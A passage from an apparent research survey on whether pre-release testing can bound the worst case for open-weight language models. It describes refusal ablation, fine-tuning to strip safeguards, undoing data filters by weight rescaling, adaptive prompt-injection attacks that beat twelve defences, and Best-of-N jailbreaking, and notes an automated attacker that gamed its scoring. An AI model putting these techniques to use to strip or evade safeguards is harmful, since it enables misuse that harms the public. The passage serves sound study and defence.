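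Testing every known attack is also more work than it sounds, because attackers can combine methods. Kuo and colleagues found that combinations sometimes matter. On a SEAM-protected model with 3 billion parameters, prefilling succeeded 20% of the time and ablation 41%, but the two together succeeded 80% of the time. TamperBench's nine attacks, which don't include ablation, form 36 pairs, each with its own settings to search.

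### Training against ablation

Once an attack technique is known, developers can train a model to resist it. Kuo and colleagues did this with abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART (abliteration is another name for refusal-direction ablation). ART is structured like TAR but simulates a different attack. At each training step, it computes a refusal direction for every layer, removes the one whose removal most increases harmful compliance, and computes the weight changes that would make harmful answers less likely in the edited model. It then applies those changes to the original weights and also trains the original model to keep refusing.

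On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART reduced ablation's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. When the attacker combined ablation with prefilling against ART alone, the rate was still 67%, down from 96%.

When ART was the only defence, it also raised the share of harmless requests that the small model refused from zero to 11%. When added to TAR, it lowered that share from 13.5% to 5%. Kuo and colleagues describe the overall drawbacks as modest, though a chatbot that refuses one in nine harmless requests would annoy most of its users.

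On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone cut ablation's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. TAR with ART gave the paper's best combined result, with success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for ablation. An attacker who can choose either method would still succeed about two times in three by using ablation.

ART's designers produced these figures by attacking it with much the same form of ablation that it simulates during training. TAR and SEAM also looked strongest in their designers' tests. An attacker who knew about ART could compute the direction from different prompts, or remove several directions at once. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first step and expect that stronger defences are possible.

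ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) also simulates ablation during training. Hossain and colleagues included a ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B among their 21 models, and fine-tuning defeated its safeguards, as it did the others'. Its worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74, and they did not list it among the defences that showed even a partial improvement. TamperBench did not test it against ablation, the one attack it was trained against.

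## Can testers measure the worst case without predicting the technique?

Refusal training and tamper-resistant training both tend to fail once other people have the weights, so in worst-case testing the tester removes the safeguards and measures what the model can then do. If the model is little help to an attacker without its safeguards, it hardly matters whether attackers remove them by fine-tuning, by ablation or by some method nobody has invented yet. This argument holds up well for new ways of removing refusals, but less well for new ways of making a model more capable, because those raise the capability that the tester measured.

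### Leaving refusals out of the calculation

The argument follows from the rough formula that Dombrowski and colleagues use, compliance multiplied by accuracy. Compliance can't exceed 100%, so a jailbreak can't raise the product above the model's accuracy unless it also makes the model more accurate.

Their results for the Llama 3 family suggest how much a tester can miss by leaving refusals in place. They stripped the safeguards from models of 1 to 70 billion parameters by fine-tuning and by refusal-direction ablation, but used only fine-tuning on a 405-billion-parameter model because it was too large for them to run ablation on. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while stripped versions complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% in the smallest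 to about 85% in the largest. Effective capability stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, large or small, so anyone who tested only the released versions would have seen little sign that the larger ones were more dangerous.

The researchers could measure accuracy without removing refusals. Models rarely refuse the proxy questions, and the software records which of the four answer letters has the highest probability, even if the model's most likely reply is a refusal.

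Multiple-choice scores can miss damage caused by the removal method, though. On harmless trivia questions that needed written answers, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models, while the ablated models did about as well as the originals. A worst-case tester in 2023 could have used fine-tuning but not ablation, which appeared in June 2024, and so would probably have underestimated how good the answers could become. A tester can rely on the argument only if the removal method leaves the model's abilities intact, which they can check by comparing the modified model with the original on harmless tasks.

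### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b before release was more ambitious. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to gather specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. OpenAI took the attacker's role and used its own best training methods to make the model stop refusing, and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

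Removing refusals was the easy part. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model counts as "High" in biology if it would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI reported in the model card that gpt-oss-120b in its default form did not reach the indicative thresholds for High in any of the three areas the framework tracks. It ran the worst-case test to find out whether an attacker could push the model over those thresholds.

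The researchers compared the modified versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the biology version beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 when that model had a web browser. Most of the biology version's gains came from ending refusals and using a browser.

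The extra cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and in simulated networks neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Many failures came from mismanaging time, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. The researchers tried several other ways to draw out more ability, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker might manage that offline, but that many attempts on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

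OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability available from open-weight models without advancing the frontier much, and this contributed to its decision to release the model.

In its comparison with other open-weight models, OpenAI gave the extra training to gpt-oss but not to DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison therefore understates what an attacker could do with those three models, and probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them than it was. This bias favors caution in a decision about gpt-oss. But the worst case for the other three remains unknown, and an attacker who wanted the most capable open-weight model could have picked one of them.

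Other flaws matter more because they could make the measured ceiling too low. The researchers acknowledged that their training sets were fairly small and had gaps, and that more elaborate software around the model might have improved its scores. They also thought restoring the material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might add more than their method did. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the methodology and made 17 recommendations. The review was deliberately narrow, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. The review is evidence that qualified outsiders looked for gaps, but it is weaker than an independent repeat of the test.

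### Gains that come after the test

Once a tester has set refusals aside, the remaining uncertainty is about what the model can do, and the tester can measure that only with the methods available at the time. For example, much of the gain in the gpt-oss biology result came from a browser, which is a tool outside the weights. If someone builds a better browsing tool two years later, it will work with the same frozen model.

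In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to use tools or having it check several answers. They estimated that most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. They compared published results rather than running new experiments, and a technique that helps on one benchmark may do nothing on another.

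More recent measurements point in the same direction, at least for some models. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip that rents for a few dollars an hour. That was enough, without outside help, to improve an AI agent's performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting point (a rise from 50% to 70%, for example, would be a 40% improvement). They argue that hacking lends itself to such improvement because an attacker can easily check whether an attempt worked, and may be paid when it does.

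OpenAI spent far more on gpt-oss and gained much less in cybersecurity. The two studies used different models and different puzzles, so the contrast may not mean much. OpenAI attributed its result to the extensive training in general agent skills that gpt-oss had already received. If that is right, a developer who trains a model extensively before release leaves less for attackers to gain cheaply afterwards, and a worst-case test of that model should stay accurate for longer.

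The worst case can also depend on models the developer doesn't control. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that with help from a stronger closed model, Llama 3.3 70B could close about 39% of the gap between them in one hazardous field, and that more capable closed models produced larger gains. A frozen model's worst case may therefore get worse whenever another company releases a more capable model, even if nobody invents a new technique.

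None of these studies repeated a developer's worst-case test on the same model with later methods, which would be the most direct way to measure how much the worst case grows as techniques improve. OpenAI's methods in 2025 were probably ahead of what most outsiders could use, so its test may have covered much of what attackers would try for some time afterwards. A smaller developer that tested with public tools would have less of a head start.

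### Filtering the training data

If a worst-case test measures what a model can do without its refusals, a developer can improve the result only by making the model less capable in the dangerous area. One way is to keep the relevant material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. They trained some on unfiltered text and others on text with documents related to dual-use biology removed.

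The filter flagged documents that contained enough terms from a list. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, far more than guessing, so they discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version that hid the options from the model, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

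Filtering ought to protect against techniques not yet invented, as long as they only remove refusals. Ablation and jailbreaks draw on knowledge a model already has, and these models had very little of the dangerous knowledge. An attacker has to add it, either by training the model on it or by supplying it in the prompt.

#### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after the main training run. One of these methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not bring back any biology knowledge in the filtered models.

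They were cautious about the 10,000-step figure because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning probably has the skills and equipment to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expected good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to produce. They also described their attacks as only a lower bound on the worst case. The models were small, had not been trained to follow instructions, and were less capable than other open-weight models of their size.

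Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. The researchers attacked models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and those models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They guess that helping with biology requires precise facts found in a small share of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to comply requires no particular facts.

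#### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Filtering gave much less protection when the models could look things up. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, so combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

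O'Brien and colleagues observed that someone who can find the right passage could just read it, so the model may add little. That seems right when one abstract contains the answer. It is less reassuring when the model has a search tool and can combine many sources, which is closer to how people now use these systems. Filtering the training data doesn't prevent that, and the model's lack of knowledge will offer less protection as search tools improve.

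#### Halving the data had no clear effect on gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, and reduced several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* examines the effect of this reduction by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models scored about the same on general tests, so if the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have scored lower in biology. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did not score lower.

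This was not a controlled experiment, because the two models presumably differed in other ways too. Still, the result isn't surprising. If a fact appears in 1,000 documents and a developer discards half of them at random, about 500 remain, which may be plenty for a large model to learn it. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document that its list caught, so far fewer copies of any fact would have survived. The contrast suggests that a filter's thoroughness matters a great deal, and that we learn little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data until someone measures the effect. OpenAI's researchers saw a possible consolation in their result, because if losing half the data affected gpt-oss so little, an attacker might not gain much quickly by training it on more biology text.

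### What it costs to undo a filter

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of undoing data filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, with a larger drop in bigger models, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, in the largest model, cost between $47 and $79 in computing.

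These models are small compared with chatbots, and predicting properties of viral proteins is far from making anything dangerous. The researchers also already had the missing data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues were counting on attackers not having it. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that one full fine-tuning run would cost about $50 if the attacker had a suitable dataset. That is less than the $200 in the forum post on tamper resistance. They also noted that some attackers may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

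Scale may help defenders. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. The effect grew with model size, reaching a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in learning medical text in the largest models. That figure measures how far filtering sets a model back, not what an attack would cost. Maiwald and colleagues also found that bigger models cost more to restore, but restoring a model with 3 billion parameters still cost under $100.

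*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text from the main training run and also interleaved steps that increased the loss on that text by adding the gradient to the weights instead of subtracting it. In models with 1 billion parameters, catching up with an unfiltered model then took an attacker more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as it did after filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to a $50 attack, which is only a guess, the attack would cost about $1,000. Like the strongest results for TAR and SEAM, this ratio comes from the method's own designers.

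### A filtered model can learn faster than it seems

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, attacked the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* more than a year after their release. They used the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same model. Take a tiny model with two weights:

output = *a* × *b* × input

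With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 it gives the same outputs as with *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, because only the product matters. But the two versions learn at different speeds. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so one small training step changes the product by approximately

−step size × *g* × (*a*² + *b*²)

where *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. The last factor is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second, so the same step moves the second version about 50 times as far. An attacker can rescale a downloaded model in this way without any training or data, and the model will behave just as before until fine-tuning begins.

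The researchers fine-tuned the models on biology questions for 293 steps. On the questions used for training, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. Rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy to 69.3%. On questions it had not trained on, rescaling raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 54.0%, closing a little over half of the gap with the unfiltered model's 60.0%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, so a model can look tamper-resistant without lacking any knowledge.

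Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights were scaled, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They ran each attack three times, and the results varied by about five points between runs, so the remaining gap on new questions could be real or noise. Their runs were also far shorter than 10,000 steps. In the two-weight example, an attacker could get much the same effect with a bigger step size, and a more careful search of ordinary settings might likewise have achieved some of the gain in the real models. Even if so, the original attacks were weaker than they could have been.

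Rescalings of this kind were in the research literature by 2017, well before anyone trained these models, so the original testers could have tried one.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument that doesn't depend on its experiments. Suppose the input *x* is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is *x* itself, and the model predicts *a* × *x*. If the developer releases it with *a* = 0, it always predicts zero, so its output reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves *a* from 0 to 1, and every prediction is then correct. The model learned this quickly because the input already contained the answer and the model only had to output it. The same may be true to a lesser degree of a filtered language model, because it still knows a lot of ordinary biology that would help it learn the missing part.

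Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow an attack, but they reject the idea that a model's ignorance at release can guarantee slow learning afterwards. That guarantee would also require a limit on how much progress any permitted attack can make at each step, and nobody has yet worked out such a limit for models of this kind.

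## What can a test before release prove about attacks nobody has invented?

Without a proven limit on what attackers can do, testers can report only what particular attacks achieved. A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that the attack did not work with the settings and effort used. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an experiment on a defence can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

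### Every measured rate is a lower bound

Suppose a tester tries five attacks on a model, and the best of them gets harmful answers to 12% of requests. An attacker could use the same attack, so the worst case is at least 12%. In general,

worst-case success rate ≥ highest success rate among the attacks tried

The difference between the two sides might be nothing or 80 percentage points, and the test results can't show which.

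The inequality also depends on an accurate judge, because counting failed attacks as successes makes the right-hand side too high. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked apparent successes by hand. One of their automated attackers had learned to raise its score by exploiting a quirk of the scoring instead of breaking the defence.

The known worst case for a frozen model can get worse but never better, because a downloaded copy stays vulnerable to every attack that has ever worked on it. Capability tests, such as OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, also give only lower bounds on what a model can do.

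### No successes in 3,000 attempts

Statistics can turn a run of failures into an upper bound, under a strict condition. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 independent attempts to get a harmful answer and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^3000. Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

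If the true rate were above 0.1%, a run of failures this long would happen less than one time in 20. The tester can therefore give 0.1% as an upper bound with 95% confidence.

Even without a new technique, an attacker whose attempts succeed 0.1% of the time has an even chance of at least one success after about 700 attempts, and a 95% chance after 3,000. Someone with a downloaded model can run that many with a simple script.

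The attempts also have to be independent. If the tester wrote 100 prompts and tried 30 small variations of each, the variations of a prompt would probably tend to fail together. If they always did, the test would amount to only 100 independent attempts, and the upper bound would rise to about 3%.

The strictest condition is that the bound applies only to attempts produced by the same process as the 3,000, such as one team of red teamers, one list of prompts or one search program. A new technique is a different process. For example, the human-written jailbreaks in HarmBench never succeeded against Llama 2-Chat 70B. A bound calculated from those failures would have been correct for more jailbreaks of the same kind, but it would not have applied to refusal-direction ablation, which did work on that model. Making three million attempts instead of 3,000 would have tightened the bound to one in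 a million, but the bound still would not have applied to ablation.

To bound the success of future techniques this way, a tester would need a random sample of all the techniques people will ever invent. Nobody can draw such a sample, but testers can hold back some known attacks as a rough substitute.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much tests with a fixed list of attacks can understate the worst case. They attacked 12 published defences, for most of which the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, with methods adapted to each one. They used several kinds of automated attack and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

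Ten of the 12 tests concerned prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The other two tests, of RPO and Circuit Breakers, concerned jailbreaks.

| Approach | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for both |
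| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Succeeded in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | About 90% or more for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Succeeded in every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

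MetaSecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on the fixed attacks from the same benchmark and saw rates as low as 1%. Circuit Breakers, the activation-scrambling method that O'Brien and colleagues combined with data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, is part of the weights, unlike a filter or an added instruction. Attacks that changed only the prompt still got past it every time.

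The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show most clearly that testing with a fixed list of attacks can miss a model's weaknesses. The benchmark's own fixed attacks never succeeded against it, with or without a defence. An automated search that adapted to the model's replies succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, and between 47% and 81% of the time with one.

Spotlighting and PIGuard did lower the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini, from 75% to 47% and 49% respectively. Nasr and colleagues think a larger search would overcome this resistance, but they didn't run one. PIGuard also made the systems less useful. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 39%.

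The adaptive results are themselves lower bounds. In 29 scenarios attempted by both the search and human competitors, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had one run. Still, a developer who relied on the search alone would have counted nearly a third of these scenarios as safe.

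None of this required a new kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues set out to show that existing ideas, applied carefully, were enough, and they noticed no completely new strategy among those the search found. As with the re-tests of tamper-resistant models, a developer could have found these weaknesses before release by trying harder. The results can't show how a defence that survived such an effort would fare against an attack nobody had yet invented.

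### A proof that covers attacks nobody has tried

For a formal certificate, researchers define a set of changes that an attacker may make, then prove a claim about every change in the set, including those nobody has thought of. The proof doesn't rely on trying attacks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does this for text added to a harmful request, such as the adversarial suffixes that Zou and colleagues had published that July.

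Erase-and-check uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. It applies the filter to the whole prompt, then to the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit of *d* tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the method labels the prompt harmful.

Take a harmful request of 12 tokens to which an attacker has added a three-token suffix. After three deletions, the remaining text is exactly the original request. If the filter recognises that request, the method must flag the prompt, whatever the three tokens were and however the attacker found them. The guarantee is therefore

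share of attacked prompts flagged ≥ share of the original requests that the filter flags

for every suffix of up to *d* tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10^89 possible suffixes of length 20, far too many to test.

Kumar and colleagues calculated the right-hand side without any attacks, by running the filter on plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Llama 2, used as the filter, flagged 92% of 520 requests, and a small classifier they trained for the purpose flagged all 120 requests they had kept for testing, so the certified rates were 92% and 100%. With the limit set at 20 deletions, the two versions also labelled 97% and 98% of harmless prompts correctly.

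The proof also covers text added in the middle of a request and single tokens scattered through it. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered tokens, and included this case partly to show that their approach could handle threats that had not yet appeared. It is a narrow example of proving something about attacks before anyone has invented them.

However, the computing time rises steeply as the set of changes grows. For scattered tokens, the small classifier took about a third of a second to check one prompt when allowing for two added tokens, and 28 seconds when allowing for six. Allowing for 20 in a prompt of 100 tokens would require checking more than 10^20 versions.

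#### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee applies only if the prompt contains the original request in full, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it or splits it across several messages. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the request itself as future work. A many-shot prompt only adds text, but it can add tens of thousands of tokens, and they ran the method with limits of 30 added tokens or fewer.

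The guarantee covers unfamiliar additions to a request, but ordinary testing is still needed to show how often the filter recognises the request itself. The Llama 2 version missed 8% of the plain requests, so an attacker could send those unchanged. The small classifier missed none of its 120, but by the same arithmetic as in the 3,000-attempt example, that result is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2.5% on similar requests. There is no figure for harmful requests unlike those in AdvBench.

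The guarantee doesn't hold against someone who downloads the weights. The proof covers a filter and a chat model working together, and that person can run the chat model alone. Building the filter into the weights wouldn't fix this, because the proof assumes that the filter is fixed and only the prompt varies, so it no longer applies once an attacker edits the weights.

A useful certificate for an open-weight model would have to cover changes to the weights, perhaps all changes up to a certain size. But the attacker decides how large a change to make, just as they decide how long to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues conclude that protection against tampering can at most make tampering onerous.

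A business that uses an open-weight model to read its email has no reason to remove a defence against prompt injection, because the defence protects the business itself. Nasr and colleagues did not test one group of such defences because most of the attacks in their study would have been guaranteed to fail. These systems decide which actions to take before they read any untrusted text, so the text can't change the plan. They suit only a limited range of tasks, since an assistant often has to read something before it knows what to do next. Where they fit, their design gives protection that doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the attack.

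### Proofs that a working attack must exist

Some theorists have tried to prove that no amount of safety training can rule out jailbreaks. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a chat model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Safety training makes the badly behaved component's share, *w*, very small but not zero.

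The model continues whatever text it receives, so each sentence in the prompt is evidence about which writer is producing the text. A sentence much more typical of the bad writer raises the odds of that writer. The theorem assumes that a typical sentence from the bad writer multiplies those odds by at least e^β, where β measures how different the two writers are.

Suppose the bad writer's share is one in a million and β is 5, so each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. After three sentences, the odds have risen by a factor of about 3.3 million, and the bad writer is now more than three times as likely as the good one. The theorem gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is enough to bring the model's behaviour within a distance ε of the bad writer's, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good):

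length = (log(1/*w*) + log(1/ε) + log 4) ÷ β

With *w* at one in a million, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the answer is about 3.5 sentences. If the developer makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the answer rises only to about 4.9 sentences. Tests that sample the model's ordinary behaviour would show a thousandfold improvement, but the attacker would need just one or two more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues tried this on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They could not extract the supposed bad writer from inside it, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly as a stand-in and used the copy's text as the prompt. A few sentences were enough to make the original model misbehave, roughly as the formula predicted. Adding the model's default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The two behaviours tested, statements about agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, were mild,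 so the experiment is weak evidence about requests for dangerous technical help.

#### What the theorem assumes

Anyone can describe a model's output as a blend of better and worse parts, but Wolf and colleagues' theorem also assumes that one part behaves badly whatever the prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest as the text gets longer. They acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether real models meet these assumptions. The theorem also measures behavior only in the next sentence, and a model that starts badly may recover or may be unable to give useful help.

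The clearest way to avoid the theorem's result is to reduce *w* to zero, because the theorem covers training that makes a behaviour rare but not training that removes it. The theorem also concerns behaviour, not knowledge. A model trained on filtered data might adopt the bad writer's manner and still get the biology wrong, so the theorem is compatible with the protection that O'Brien and colleagues found.

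Developers can also limit the length of prompts, as Wolf and colleagues suggest, or control the model while it is generating text. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) claims a method for controlling generation that produces safe responses with a probability approaching one. This guarantee is only as good as its definition of "safe". It doesn't have to conflict with the theorem, which mainly concerns a model continuing a prompt by itself. Kumar and colleagues' certificate doesn't conflict with the theorem either, because a filter can block a prompt that would have worked on the model.

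Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They separate a prompt's subject from its wording and allow the attacker to change only the wording. They prove that safety training can't prevent jailbreaks if it leaves the harmful material from the main training run in the model. As evidence that it does, they cite experiments in which changing the decoding settings was enough to draw out harmful answers. Like Wolf and colleagues' theorem, the result doesn't cover a model from which the material has been removed. Su and colleagues also propose a change to the usual training method and report that it made models more resistant to jailbreaks on both AdvBench and HarmBench.

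*[WIP] Jailbreak Paradox* (2024), a paper marked as work in progress, makes the more sweeping claim that nobody can build a perfect detector of jailbreaks. Even if this is right, a detector that misses one jailbreak in a million could still be possible. The paper also suggests that prevention is not difficult once people know an attack strategy. That may be true of a hosted model whose owner can respond, but it doesn't help with copies that people have already downloaded.

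#### What publishing the weights changes

Someone misusing a downloaded copy can ignore limits on prompt length and control during generation. They also don't need the theorem, because making the badly behaved stand-in takes a fine-tuning run, which already gives them a model that misbehaves without any special prompt.

The theorem matters more for services built on open-weight models. An attacker could download the model a company uses, fine-tune a private copy to behave badly, and send text from the copy to the company's chatbot. Wolf and colleagues did much the same in their experiment, except that they ran both models themselves. The company can add a filter or limit prompt length. It can also watch for repeated attempts, but the attacker can do most of the preparation on their own computer, where the company cannot see it.

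## Can new kinds of attack be found or forecast before release?

Researchers can imitate an unknown attack by hiding a known one from the people who build a defence. They have also extrapolated from small tests to large ones, predicted how a fixed model will fare against stronger attackers, and set AI agents to search for better attacks. These methods can forecast fairly well what a known technique will do when scaled up, but so far none has produced a new class of attack.

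### Hiding attacks from the defenders

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels slightly. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images with an attack and teach the model to label them correctly. In 2019 most researchers tested these models with the same type of attack used in training, typically one that could change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount.

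Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models against various attacks and tested them on others that they had not met in training. Existing attacks were too much alike for this, so the researchers invented four more, including one that adds artificial fog to the image and one that adds snow. For each attack they calculated

score = 100 × accuracy of the defended model ÷ accuracy of models trained against that attack

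with both accuracies added up over six strengths of attack. A score of 100 means that the defence works as well as if its designers had known about the attack. The table shows models trained against the per-pixel attack.

| Strength of training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score against the training attack | Average score against six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
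| Moderate | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Strong | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Strongest | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who tested only with the familiar attack would have chosen the strongly trained model, which did worse against the withheld attacks than the moderately trained one. Training against another standard attack, which limits the overall size of the change to an image, carried over better to the withheld attacks, but its best average was only 50.7.

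The withheld attacks were new only to the defence, since someone had to think of each one, such as fog, before testers could use it. All six work by altering the image. The test also stops being useful once developers train on it, so Kang and colleagues advise against this.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines a threat model as a list, for each input, of the altered versions an attacker may use. An unforeseen attacker's list contains every version the defender planned for and at least one more. The attacker picks the most damaging version, so the worst case on the longer list is at least as bad for the defender as the worst case on the shorter one. These lists contain only inputs, so they can't include refusal-direction ablation, which changes the model itself.

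For language models, the nearest equivalents mostly arise by accident, when somebody attacks a published defence with a technique that its designers had no chance to try. The failures of TAR and SEAM against ablation don't qualify, because ablation was already public. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) provides a better case, because it tested a new attack on circuit breaking, a defence that had appeared earlier the same year. The attack got harmful answers to 52% of requests from a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breaking, compared with 94% from an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The two models differ in more than the defence, but some protection seems to have carried over to the new attack, as it did with images.

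The attack was not very new, though, because it works by repetition, which Zou and colleagues had already used in July 2023.

### Forecasting more of the same attack

Hughes and colleagues make small random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambled letters or odd capitals, and keep sending new versions until one gets a harmful answer. On 159 requests from HarmBench, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once with the unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. Allowing up to 100 altered versions raised that to 41%, and 10,000 raised it to 78%. People checked every answer that the automated judge flagged.

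Anthropic's curve for many-shot prompting lets a developer estimate the effect of long prompts from tests of shorter ones. Hughes and colleagues found a similar curve for the number of attempts, N:

−log(attack success rate) = *a* × N^(−*b*)

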